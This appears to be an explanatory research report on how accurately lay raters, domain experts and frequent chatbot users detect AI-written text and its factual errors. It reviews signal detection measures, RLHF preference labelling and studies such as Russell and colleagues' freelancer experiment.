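# How rater expertise and chatbot experience affect the detection of AI-written text and its errors

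## The three judgments asked of raters, and how their accuracy is measured

In human evaluation of AI text, people read what a language model has produced and record a judgment about it. Researchers use it to find out whether readers can tell machine writing from human writing, and whether they notice the model's mistakes. Companies that build language models also pay people to compare a model's answers, then train the model on those comparisons. The literature calls these people annotators, evaluators or labelers, and this report calls them all raters. Some raters know the subject of the text, some have read a lot of machine writing, and many have neither kind of knowledge. Whether either kind helps depends on what the rater has to judge, and tasks that look alike can require quite different judgments.

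### One answer, three questions

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. It answered that he completed "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. The answer reads well, the university is right, and the title is plausible for a machine learning dissertation. But Kalai finished in 2001, and his dissertation was titled "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning".

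A rater might have to say whether a person or a machine wrote this answer. This is authorship detection, and because the evidence for it is in the wording, a rater who has never heard of Kalai can still attempt it. Or the rater might have to say whether the answer is correct. The wording doesn't help here, because the invented title is as plausible as the real one, so the rater has to know the fact or look it up. The false title is a substantive error, a mistake in what the text says rather than in its style. Finally, the rater might have to say whether the answer is better than another one. Given the same question, the DeepSeek chatbot supplied a different false title and placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005. A rater choosing between the two could reasonably prefer ChatGPT's answer, which at least has the right university. The record of that choice is a preference label, and it does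 not show that both answers are wrong.

These judgments are separate, and in particular, machine authorship does not show that a text is false, since both people and machines write true and false things. Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, used 220 tweets on subjects such as vaccines and evolution, divided equally among true and false tweets from Twitter users and true and false tweets from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. They asked the same 697 people to judge both whether tweets were true and whether a human or AI wrote them. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, likewise have participants rate the source of a news text on one slider and its authenticity on another. They object to simpler designs because a single choice between "real" and "fake" misclassifies a machine's paraphrase of a true story.

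An error may be a clue to whether a human or an AI wrote a text, but which one it suggests depends on the material. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) collected short answers to questions about what characters in a story think or intend. Of 400 human answers, 105 fell short of full marks, compared with one of 120 from GPT-4, so a mistake would have suggested a human author. Zhao and colleagues removed every incorrect answer to keep raters from using this shortcut. High AI accuracy on one subject doesn't guarantee high accuracy on another. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had four physicians grade 150 AI answers to patients' questions, and 44% were rated low in accuracy.

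### Who the raters are

Much of the research relies on lay crowdworkers, whom researchers hire through an online platform without requiring training in the subject of the text. A domain expert has professional knowledge of that subject, as a physician does when the text is medical advice. A frequent chatbot user often works with language models, whatever the subject, such as a copywriter who edits machine drafts every day.

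One person can belong to several of these groups. A physician who often drafts letters with a chatbot is both a domain expert and a frequent chatbot user. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) recruited all nine of its raters from the freelancing platform Upwork, and five of them used language models heavily for writing. How a study recruits its raters is therefore a weak guide to what they know.

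The meaning of "expert" also varies between studies. Russell and colleagues apply it to those five heavy users. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*, use it in two senses. The human experts of the title supplied the answers that were compared with ChatGPT's (some of these were popular answers by web users), while the "experts" who rated the answers were eight frequent users of ChatGPT. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, by Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), the experts are students and researchers who work on language models. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, they are physicians. Loth and colleagues measured "domain expertise" by how familiar participants said they were with fake news. Readers therefore have to check who the raters were, because a claim that experts can spot AI text may not be about professionals such as physicians or lawyers.

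### How a preference label trains a model

Developers commonly use preference labels in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, which assigns each answer a single number (*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, 2026). Training raises that number for the kind of answer raters chose and lowers it for the kind they passed over. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher numbers. Nothing in this procedure checks an answer against the facts. If raters overlook the mistake in a fluent answer and choose it over a correct but clumsy one, the reward model will tend to score such answers higher, and the language model will produce more of them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*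 (2026) lists the preference for a fluent wrong answer among the common errors in preference data, and *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that overall preference scores give too little weight to factual errors. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the labels directly, but they still depend on human preference data (*Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, 2026). Collecting more labels helps against raters' random slips, but much less against a mistake that most raters miss.

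### Measuring accuracy

Measuring raters' accuracy requires knowing the right answers. Authorship is easy to establish because the researchers gathered the texts and know where each came from. Establishing correctness takes work, which is why Shekar and colleagues needed their four physicians. Questions of preference often have no right answer. Guo and colleagues asked raters to imagine that a question was their own and say which of two answers helped them more, so no reply could be marked wrong. The measures below therefore suit judgments of authorship and substantive errors, but they suit preference only where one of the two answers has a known flaw.

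The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of target items that a rater flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other items that the rater flags. In authorship detection, the targets are AI-written texts, so the FPR is the share of human-written texts that the rater calls AI-written. In error detection, the targets are texts that contain an error, so the FPR is the share of error-free texts that the rater flags as containing one.

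Suppose two raters each read 100 AI texts and 100 human texts. Rater A labels 80 of the AI texts and 60 of the human texts as AI-written, while rater B labels 40 of the AI texts and 20 of the human texts that way. Rater A is right about 80 AI texts and 40 human texts, and rater B is right about 40 AI texts and 80 human texts. Both therefore score 120 out of 200, or 60%, but rater A mislabels three times as many human texts. A university that disciplined students based on rater A's judgments would wrongly accuse most of the students who wrote their own work.

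Signal detection theory separates the two things that are going on here. It supposes that every text gives the rater a certain amount of evidence for "AI", that AI texts give more of it on average, and that the rater says "AI" whenever the evidence passes some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence from AI texts and from human texts, in units of their spread. Response bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

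d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

c = −½ [z(TPR) + z(FPR)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve. z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(80%) is 0.84. Shares below 50% give negative values, so z(40%) is −0.25 and z(20%) is −0.84. For rater A, d′ is 0.84 − 0.25, or about 0.59. For rater B, it is −0.25 − (−0.84), also about 0.59, so the two are equally good at telling the texts apart. Rater A has a bias of −0.55, a lean towards "AI", and rater B has a bias of +0.55, an equal lean towards "human".

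Plain accuracy hides this lean only when the set is balanced. If 90 of every 100 texts are AI-written, rater A scores 76% and rater B 44%, although neither judges any differently. About 98% of the texts in the study by Loth and colleagues were machine-written, so a participant who answered "machine" every time would have scored about 98%. A lean can also be justified. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes an experiment, on language models rather than people, in which the prompt gives the share of AI texts as 20, 50 or 80%. An ideal judge who is told 80% instead of 20% should multiply the odds of "AI" by sixteen for every text, but would be no better at telling AI texts from human ones. A bias measured under one set of instructions may well vanish under another.

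By these formulas, the same people can score very differently on two judgments. On average, respondents in Spitale and colleagues' study called 37% of the AI tweets and 37% of the human tweets AI-written, so their d′ for authorship was zero. They identified 91% of the false tweets as false and wrongly rejected 22% of the true ones, so their d′ for detecting false tweets was about 2.1.

A rater who makes no mistakes would have an infinite d′, because z(100%) is infinite. The usual correction, which *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) describes, is to add half an item to the number flagged and one item to the total before calculating the share. A perfect score on 30 AI and 30 human texts then gives a d′ of about 4.3. A perfect score on a longer test would give a higher d′, so very high values partly reflect the length of the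 test.

Calibration is how closely raters' confidence matches how often they are right. If raters state confidence as a percentage, well-calibrated raters are right on about 70% of the items they mark 70%. Russell and colleagues and Shekar and colleagues both used a scale from 1 to 5, whose points don't correspond to percentages, so one can only check whether accuracy rises with confidence. In authorship detection, at least, it may not, which makes a rater's confidence a poor substitute for testing their accuracy. Raters in the medical study guessed authorship at about the level of chance, and for the doctors' answers their average confidence was 3.94 both when they were right and when they were wrong. In the study by Russell and colleagues, raters with little chatbot experience did hardly better than chance but reported an average confidence of 4.03.

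### Chance levels and the form of the task

A rater's score is hard to interpret without knowing what guessing would produce. When raters judge single texts as AI or human, guessing gives 50% on a set with equal numbers of each. This holds even if a rater favors one answer: someone who says "AI" at random 70% of the time gets 70% of the AI texts right and 30% of the human ones. Guessing also gives 50% when raters see a pair of texts, exactly one of them AI-written. When they must pick the one AI text out of five, guessing is right only 20% of the time, so a score of 50%, which is chance level for single texts, is well above chance.

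Wang and colleagues list four forms of the authorship task. One is a harder kind of pair in which each text may be human or AI, giving four possible answers. The table adds the choice among five. Its last column gives the score that signal detection theory predicts for an unbiased rater with the example's d′ of 0.59.

| Task | Chance | Predicted score at d′ = 0.59 |
|---|---|---|
| One text, human or AI | 50% | 62% |
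| Two texts, exactly one by AI | 50% | 66% |
| Two texts, each by either | 25% | 38% |
| Three texts, find the odd one | 33% | 51% |
| Five texts, find the odd one | 20% | 36% |

The same ability thus yields anything from 36% to 66%, and comparing raw percentages across studies with different tasks is bound to mislead.

The theory explains why raters are more accurate with a pair of texts than with a single text. With one text, the rater compares its evidence for "AI" with a threshold that lies, at best, halfway between the averages for human and AI texts, at a distance of d′/2 from each. With a pair, the rater needs no threshold and can pick the text with more evidence for "AI". The average gap between the two texts is d′. Comparing two uncertain quantities increases the noise by a factor of √2, but the rater still gains because d′/√2 is larger than d′/2. Two answers to the same question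 also show the rater how differently it can be answered, whereas a stiff paragraph on its own may be stiff because of its topic.

Guo and colleagues gave both forms of the task to the same group of frequent ChatGPT users, who picked out ChatGPT's answer 90% of the time in English pairs and 81% of the time in single texts. If we treat 81% as an unbiased rater's score, the theory predicts 89% for pairs. For their Chinese texts it predicts 94%, and the raters scored 93%. Pairs help only if raters can see some difference between the texts. For example, one rater in the study by Wang and colleagues scored 50.7% on pairs of Vietnamese Wikipedia texts.

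Showing raters pairs of texts also changes what bias and d′ mean. A rater who knows that exactly one of the two texts is AI-written cannot favour the answer "AI", but can favour the first or second text. Researchers cancel this bias by varying the order. Without adjustment, the d′ formula gives a value for pairs that is √2 times as large as the same rater would get on single texts. Zhao and colleagues use the unadjusted formula for pairs, so their values are comparable with those from single texts only after being divided by about 1.4.

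## How lay raters judge who wrote a text

A lay rater has no special knowledge of the subject or of language models, but has some belief about how machines write. The rater looks for features of the text that fit this belief and answers "human" or "AI". This method is reasonable and would work if the belief were true. But in most experiments, and nearly always in ordinary life, nobody tells the rater the right answer, so the rater can keep a wrong belief after judging any number of texts.

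In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked raters for their reasons and recorded many of their beliefs about how people and machines write. One rater attributed a text to a person "Because it talked about love which robots know nothing about." Another took a missing Oxford comma as a human mistake because "A computer would know better." A third believed the opposite, that AI usually has terrible grammar.

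### Chance-level results with GPT-3

Clark and colleagues recruited 780 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform for small paid tasks, and gave each of them five stories, five local news articles or five recipes. People had written some of the passages, and the rest came from one model, either GPT-2 or its much larger successor GPT-3. Raters used a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". They were right 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was GPT-3. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy fell most on stories, from 62% to 48%.

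Raters who judged an even mix of GPT-3 and human passages answered "human" almost two-thirds of the time. They called about 36% of the AI texts and 35% of the human texts machine-written, so they could barely tell the two apart (d′ of about zero) and leaned towards "human" (bias of about +0.37). They were no less confident than raters who saw GPT-2's weaker writing, and in both groups about half of all answers were "definitely" human or "definitely" machine-written.

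Lay raters' tendency to judge text as human-written resembles a finding from research on lying. Jeff Hancock, a communication researcher who studies deception, explains in Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023) that people are bad at detecting lies because they trust by default. The tendency may be stronger outside the laboratory, where nobody has told readers to expect AI-written text. Molnar reports in *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message* that most people who receive an AI-written personal message do not realize it.

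Trust can't be the whole explanation, because a bias toward one answer does not by itself change d′, the measure of how well raters distinguish human from machine text. Raters also paid more attention to form than to content, although GPT-3 already wrote fluent, well-spelled English and its mistakes were more likely to be in the content. When Clark and colleagues sorted 150 of the raters' explanations, 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling, punctuation and style, 25% concerned content, and the rest were claims about what machines can or cannot do. Raters cited formality, clarity and spelling errors as evidence both for a human author and for a machine, and agreement between raters was close to chance.

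Readers may simply fall back on a text's form when they don't know its subject. In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025) asked 89 people whether articles about South Africa were true or fake, not who wrote them. South Africans relied more on what they knew of the events, while participants from other countries relied more on grammar and structure.

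### Valid and false cues

People's explanations of their own judgments are not always reliable, so a better test compares the features that sway raters with the features that distinguish the texts. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, made this comparison with short personal profiles. They collected real profiles from Airbnb, the dating site OkCupid and the freelancing site Guru, and trained versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 to imitate them. Across six experiments, 4,600 participants judged 7,600 profiles. In the three main experiments, accuracy was between 50% and 52%.

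The table gives odds ratios for some of the features Jakesch and colleagues measured. A number above 1 in the middle column means raters were more likely to suspect AI when a profile had more of the feature. A number above 1 in the last column means such profiles really were more likely to be AI-written.

| Feature of the profile | Raters suspected AI | AI had written it |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive content | 1.08 | 1.47 |
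| Nonsensical content | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Grammatical issues | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Rare word pairs | 1.04 | 0.67 |
| Contractions | 0.95 | 1.13 |
| First-person pronouns | 0.93 | no clear link |
| Family words | 0.91 | no clear link |

Raters correctly treated repetition and nonsense as signs of AI, but they gave repetition far too little weight. They also took grammatical problems, long words and unusual word pairs as signs of AI, though all of these were more common in human-written profiles. They took mentions of family and use of the first person as signs of a human writer, but the models used both about as often as people did.

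Jakesch and colleagues asked separate crowdworkers whether a profile was nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, but not who wrote it. Labeling a profile as AI-written whenever at least a third of its readers had found it nonsensical or repetitive was correct 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for participants who judged authorship directly. The comparison somewhat favors the labeling rule, because the rule pools two or three readers per profile. Still, people evidently noticed useful signs when asked about them but failed to use them when judging authorship. Because 58.8% is still a poor score, dropping the false cues would not have made anyone a good detector.

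The evidence suggests that raters only partly share the same flawed rules of thumb. Jakesch and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion about how widely these rules are shared, which Hancock also emphasizes. Agreement between participants was above chance but low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. A statistical model built from features of the texts predicted a participant's answer correctly only 57.6% of the time. Much of what influenced an individual rater was therefore either particular to that rater or random.

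However, even a weakly shared belief can be exploited. Jakesch and colleagues generated many profiles and kept the 20% that their models predicted people would take for human. Participants judged these profiles human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for real human profiles. One selected profile, for a freelance hiring site, includes the sentence "I am a mother of three and a grandmother of two." People can also make their own writing seem more human, though less effectively. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), some writers saw a warning about AI detection before they submitted their texts. Judges compared 1,999 pairs of texts, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and picked the warned writer's text as human in 54% of pairs.

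False cues can also push accuracy below chance. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery showed readers ten poems, five by famous poets and five by ChatGPT-3.5 imitating them (Gülen, 2024, *Readers pick ChatGPT over legendary poets*). Readers were right 46.6% of the time (Dibia, 2026, *Is This Book AI-Generated?*) and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. Readers who prefer the AI poems but assume that the better poem is human will be wrong more than half the time.

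Something similar may have happened in a study of short stories by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that participants rated the AI stories 6% higher in quality than the human ones. In two further experiments, 905 people each read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and had to pick the human one. They were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Raters who score 40% would score 60% if they reversed every answer, so they can perceive a difference but are misreading it. However, the second result was close to chance, and when each participant sees only one pair of stories, a single misleading pair can change the score a lot.

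### Brief training

Clark and colleagues tested whether correcting raters' false beliefs would help them detect machine-written text. They gave 1,170 new raters the same GPT-3 task, with one of three kinds of training short enough to fit at the start of a small online job. One group read instructions to watch for repetition and factual errors and to distrust grammar and style as clues. Another practised on three example passages and saw the right answer with a short explanation after each. A third group saw the same three passages, each paired with a passage from the other source (human or machine) that had the same opening, and had to pick the machine-written one.

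The table averages results over stories, news and recipes. The false positive rates are calculated from the share of "human" answers that Clark and colleagues report.

| Training | Accuracy | TPR | FPR | "Definitely" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 36% | 35% | 50% |
| Instructions | 52% | 39% | 35% | 49% |
| Examples | 55% | 50% | 39% | 65% |
| Comparison | 53% | 50% | 45% | 53% |

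Training with examples worked best and was the only method that produced a statistically significant overall gain in accuracy, though the gain was not significant for stories, news or recipes separately. Raters trained with comparisons mainly learned to answer "machine" more often. They caught 14 percentage points more of the AI texts than untrained raters did, but also wrongly flagged 10 points more of the human texts. Training with examples also doubled the share of raters' reasons that concerned content, to 50%. These raters' confidence rose more than their accuracy, with "definitely" answers up 15 points and accuracy up only five.

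Jakesch and colleagues tested feedback alone by telling half of the participants in the freelancing experiment after each profile whether they had been right. Accuracy in this group was 51.2%. The task may have been too short for feedback to help. Each person saw twelve profiles, six of them AI-written. Crowdworkers had found 13.6% of AI profiles and 9.6% of human ones nonsensical, so a typical participant would have seen about 0.8 nonsensical AI profiles and 0.6 nonsensical human ones, too small a difference to learn that nonsense is a useful sign. Feedback may require a clearer contrast or more practice to work. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) reports that targeted training with explicit feedback improved detection.

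### Lack of ability or lack of effort

Crowdworkers earn little per task and have reason to hurry, but careless reading alone does not seem to explain why they score at chance. Clark and colleagues accepted only workers with a record of over 1,000 tasks and an approval rate above 95%, and still rejected 445 people, or 18.6%, for copied, vague or irrelevant explanations. The remaining workers had at least written a usable reason for each answer, yet their accuracy was 49.9%. In an older study, *RoFT* (2020), annotators tried to find the sentence where a machine had taken over from a human writer. Among annotations from people who passed an attention check, still only 15.8% marked the exact spot.

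Paying people for accuracy did not help either. Jakesch and colleagues paid $1.40 for the task and offered half of the participants in the dating experiment another $3, more than triple the pay in total, for getting at least 9 of 12 profiles right. Those with the offer scored 51.6%, no better than those without it. The upper end of the confidence interval is a gain of about two and a half percentage points. The offer is a good test of whether people were holding back effort, but a poor test of what they might achieve with better methods, since trying harder doesn't teach them what to look for.

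In the dating and freelancing experiments, participants spent a median of 14.3 seconds on each profile of 60 to 90 words. That is a pace of more than 250 words a minute, which leaves no time for a second reading. But participants who took longer were no more accurate. Self-reported technical knowledge did not help either, and people with a university degree were about one percentage point less accurate than those without.

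Lack of effort therefore explains the worst answers, but not why the people who were trying still performed at chance on average. None of these experiments shows what lay raters could do after hours of practice on long texts. Clark and colleagues tried a more demanding exercise, in which workers rewrote machine text to make it more human. Fewer than 30% of the workers finished, and over half of the submitted work was unusable, so the platform limits how much effort researchers can get at such pay rates.

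### More recent evidence

Most of the results so far come from models replaced years ago. A broader and newer test, by Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, gives a slightly better picture. They collected 9,164 judgments from 214 participants on 500 texts in ten genres, half by people and half by language models, and kept 7,943 after quality screening. Accuracy was around 59%, and participants leaned slightly towards answering "human". For an unbiased rater, that accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 0.46, so participants had some ability to tell the texts apart, but not enough to support an accusation against any single author. They hardly improved with practice (a learning effect of 0.1–0.2%). Some personal characteristics affected accuracy, but age did not.

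Accuracy also depended on a text's genre and on which model produced it. Texts with a factual or fixed format were easier to identify than more complex genres. In *Real or Fake Text?* (2022), players also spotted GPT-2's recipes more easily than its stories or news, and common-sense errors made up 26% of their reasons for recipes but only 10% for stories and news. Yet the raters in Clark and colleagues' study found GPT-2's recipes the hardest of the three. Genre alone therefore does not seem to make a text easy to identify, but a strict format helps when the model breaks it in a way the rater notices.

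Beliefs about machine writing appear to have changed since 2021. Participants in the TURING study tended to associate monotony and poor cohesion with AI, although choosing such descriptions barely affected their accuracy. Dibia studied 863 critical Amazon reviews of bestselling books and found that reviewers often used "AI-generated" to complain about shallow or formulaic writing. Some had firmer evidence, such as an author who did not exist or chatbot replies pasted into the text. Reviewers suspected AI use in 35.1% of the critical reviews of books about generative AI, but in no more than 6% for any other category. Nobody knows how many of these suspicions were correct, and reading about chatbots may itself have prompted some of them.

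Hardly any published studies of lay raters have tested models released since mid-2025. In the 2026 study by Loth and colleagues, 1,054 participants could not reliably tell machine-written news from human-written news, but the models tested included small ones with as few as 7 billion parameters. Text from newer models might be harder to detect because it contains fewer mistakes, or easier because more people have seen its style, and there is not yet enough evidence to tell which.

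AI text is clearly still distinguishable from human text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave leading language models single documents, averaging 751 words, and asked whether a person or AI had written the prose. The best models were right about 94–95% of the time, averaged over four combinations of human or AI ideas and prose. They did worst when AI had written up or polished a person's ideas, and in a smaller sample the leading models recognized only 77–81% of such texts as AI prose. These figures are not directly comparable with those for lay raters, because longer documents give a judge more evidence than a 75-word profile. People can also detect AI text. The 19 annotators in the study by Wang and colleagues, who were not a lay crowd, averaged 87.6% accuracy across nine languages.

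## Whether frequent chatbot use makes people good at recognizing AI text

Lay raters do badly largely because they look for the wrong things and nobody corrects them. People who often work with a chatbot are in a better position because they read a lot of text that they know a machine wrote. At least some of them probably learn to recognize the style. The best-known evidence for this comes from Russell and colleagues, whose nine freelancers included five heavy users. Those five did extremely well, but what the result means depends heavily on how Russell and colleagues found them.

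### Nine freelancers and 300 articles

Russell and colleagues took 150 nonfiction articles from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and had a language model write a counterpart to each from its title, subtitle and approximate length. They divided the resulting 300 articles into five batches of 60, each half human and half AI. Raters read one article at a time, without its title, and did not know that the articles had counterparts. They labeled each article as human or AI, stated their confidence, highlighted the passages that had influenced them and wrote a paragraph of explanation. They completed about 8 to 12 articles an hour, and nobody told them which answers were wrong.

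All nine raters judged the first batch, in which GPT-4o had written the AI articles. The five who often used chatbots for writing and editing flagged 92.7% of the AI articles and 3.3% of the human ones. The other four flagged 56.7% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones. (The text and a table of the paper differ slightly on the false positives, with 3.3% or 4.0% for the first group and 52.5% or 51.7% for the second. The individual results of the five average 3.3%.) The sensitivities are:

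d′ (five frequent users) = z(92.7%) − z(3.3%) = 1.45 − (−1.84) ≈ 3.3

d′ (four others) = z(56.7%) − z(52%) = 0.17 − 0.05 ≈ 0.1

An unbiased rater with a d′ of 3.3 would correctly classify about 95% of texts judged one at a time, and one with a d′ of 0.1 would correctly classify 52%. If the frequent users' false positive rate is taken as 4.0%, their d′ falls only to 3.2.

Only the five frequent users went on to the other batches, which Russell and colleagues designed to be harder. The averages in the table come from the five raters' individual results.

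| Who wrote the AI articles | Average TPR | Average FPR | Errors by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 3.3% | 0 of 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 10.0% | 0 of 60 |
| GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 94.7% | 4.0% | 0 of 60 |
| o1-pro | 79.3% | 3.3% | 1 of 60 |
| o1-pro, "humanized" | 74.0% | 7.3% | 0 of 60 |

For the third batch, GPT-4o reworded its own articles sentence by sentence. The fourth came from o1-pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released during the experiments, so none of the raters had seen its writing before. For the fifth, Russell and colleagues paid the raters to list the clues they looked for and compiled the lists into a guidebook. They then gave the guidebook to o1-pro and told it to write articles that a reader using the guidebook would not recognize as AI-written.

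The majority vote of the five raters was wrong about only one article in 300, an o1-pro article that it labeled human-written. People usually quote this figure, which measures the accuracy of the panel rather than of any one rater. Individually, the five made 140 errors in 1,500 judgments, or 9.3%. If each rater made errors at that rate and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong about two articles in 300, which is close to the observed result. A teacher who relied on one rater would run a larger risk of error. Over the five batches, the raters' individual false positive rates ranged from 1.3% to 12%.

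### What the frequent users noticed

Russell and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the five raters' explanations by the kind of clue they mentioned. Vocabulary was the most common, mentioned in 53.1% of explanations, followed by sentence structure (35.9%), grammar and punctuation (24.8%), originality (23.7%) and quotations (22.3%).

The raters knew that language models of the time overused words such as "crucial", "vibrant" and "testament", tended to list things in threes, and often built sentences on the pattern "not only ... but also". They distrusted articles in which every quoted expert spoke in the same polished voice, and they expected a model to end on a cheerful summary. One rater wrote "Hello, AI" in response to a final paragraph that contained a "testament" and a "beacon of hope and inspiration".

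The four other raters looked at some of the same features but drew different conclusions. They took any fancy or uncommon word as a sign of AI, much as participants in the study by Jakesch and colleagues did with long words, while the frequent users knew which fancy words were signs of AI. The four also thought that people write more grammatically than machines, but the human articles had more small errors. They also attributed neutral prose to AI, which is a serious mistake when half of the texts are professional journalism.

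The five frequent users differed in what they looked for. Only Annotator 1 noticed the names that models give to invented people, although 63.3% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles contained a person named Emily or Sarah. Annotator 4 judged how well an article flowed and whether its details had a purpose. Annotator 5 looked for quotations that no one would say aloud. These differences help explain why the group's vote was so much better than the individual judgments, and they suggest that each rater could have learned something from the others.

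Valid cues sometimes misled the frequent users too. When they wrongly flagged a human-written article, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, usually because the journalist had used a word like "delve" or "crucial". People also use these words, though less often than models do.

### What happened when the model changed

Annotator 2 caught 29 of 30 GPT-4o articles without a false alarm, but caught only 24 of 30 Claude articles and wrongly flagged nine human ones. With the correction for perfect scores, d′ fell from about 3.8 to 1.3. Annotator 2 relied on vocabulary more than the others did, had never used Claude and did not know which words it favored. Unfamiliarity with a model alone does not explain the drop, because three of the other annotators had not used Claude either and each caught at least 29 of its 30 articles.

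Annotator 3's TPR fell much further. It was 86.7% in the first batch, 100% with Claude and 93.3% with paraphrased text, then fell to 16.7% with o1-pro and 0% with humanized o1-pro. Annotator 3 missed 55 of the 60 AI articles in the last two batches and accounted for 61 of the five raters' 98 misses across the whole study.

Most of the collapse came from a change in what Annotator 3 counted as evidence of a human author. The new model, o1-pro, used more contractions and colloquial phrases, which Annotator 3 took as signs of a person. Formality appeared in none of this rater's explanations for the second and third batches, but in 66.7% of those for o1-pro and 83.3% of those for its humanized articles. In the fourth batch, Annotator 3 called 55 of the 60 articles human. The five flagged as AI were all AI-written, so the rater still had some ability to distinguish AI from human text (a d′ of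 about 1.2), but a very strong bias towards answering "human" obscured it. In the fifth batch, the only article that Annotator 3 flagged was written by a person.

The other four raters still had TPRs of 86.7% to 100%, even on articles that o1-pro had written to evade the raters' own list of clues. They adapted by looking for different things. With o1-pro, they wrote more about what made an article sound human, noting for example that journalists repeat "says" where a model tends to use "notes" or "explains". In the humanized articles, they noticed too many titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." But greater suspicion could also lead to more false positives. Annotator 1 still caught 27 of the 30 humanized articles but wrongly flagged seven of the 30 human ones, up from two in the batch before. The raters as a group sensed that the task had become harder, and they gave 15.1% of their judgments in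 the last batch the lowest possible confidence rating.

The skill can last through a change of model or disappear suddenly. Russell and colleagues gave no feedback between batches, so Annotator 3 had no way to know which had happened. Nor would someone who had hired this rater based on the first three batches.

### How Russell and colleagues found the five

The paper's appendix describes a stricter procedure than its main text does. The main text reports that four people with backgrounds like the first strong performer's did similarly well, which suggests that anyone with that background would.

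Russell and colleagues first tested five freelancers of varied backgrounds. Four were close to chance, and the fifth, who edited machine-written drafts every day, was nearly perfect. The researchers then recruited ten more people like the fifth, all of whom had a professional background in writing or editing, often used language models and had edited their output. Each recruit started with five articles from the first batch that no more than two of the original freelancers had judged correctly. Five of the ten got at least four right and continued with the rest of the batch. Four of those five got at least 54 of the 60 articles right and joined the group that the paper calls experts.

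The frequent users' results on the first batch are partly a product of the entry requirement, since anyone who scored below 90% was excluded. (Annotator 3 scored exactly 54 out of 60, the minimum.) The other four batches are a fairer test because they came after the selection. On those, the five averaged a TPR of 85.5% and an FPR of 6.2%, for a d′ of about 2.6. That is lower than 3.3 but still far better than chance, and the material was mostly harder. Selection therefore can't explain the skill, because someone who was guessing would almost never get 54 of 60 articles right, let alone do it again on new ones.

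Selection weakens the inference from these five people to frequent users in general. Only four of ten recruits with the ideal background met the standard, though the other six may also have been good. The short test consisted of unusually hard articles, and if all ten recruits had recognized such articles 70% of the time, about half would have failed it. The five who failed never rated the full batch, so their ordinary accuracy is unknown. Nobody screened ten people with little chatbot experience in the same way, so there is no pass rate to compare. Russell and colleagues acknowledge that some people unfamiliar with language models may turn out to be reliable detectors, and say that they wanted to find the upper limit of human performance. Seeking out the best raters makes sense for that purpose, but it's a poor way to learn what an average user can do.

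Later papers tend to drop these qualifications. *Beyond Detection* (2026), on writing in education, presents the result as a finding about people who regularly write with language models. It adds that their ability extended to o1-pro, which is true of the panel but not of Annotator 3. Dibia describes the raters as people who use language models daily for writing, though three of the five said they used them weekly.

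### Earlier and broader tests of experienced users

Two years earlier, Guo and colleagues had compared frequent users with novices less selectively. They tested eight frequent users and nine people who had never heard of ChatGPT. When the volunteers saw a question with a single answer, the novices detected 48% of ChatGPT's answers in English and 54% in Chinese, compared with 81% and 86% for the frequent users. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and the paper in January 2023, so the frequent users had at most about two months of practice. Either people can learn the style quickly or the first ChatGPT was easy to recognize, and both may well be true.

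These percentages are true positive rates, and Guo and colleagues did not report how often either group mistook a human answer for ChatGPT's. A volunteer who attributed every answer to ChatGPT would have scored 100%. The frequent users also judged pairs of answers, where a tendency to suspect AI could not raise their scores. They scored 90% in English and 93% in Chinese, which correspond to a d′ of about 1.8 and 2.1 on the scale for single texts. The frequent users could therefore tell the answers apart. It is less certain that the novices could not, because they were not tested on pairs.

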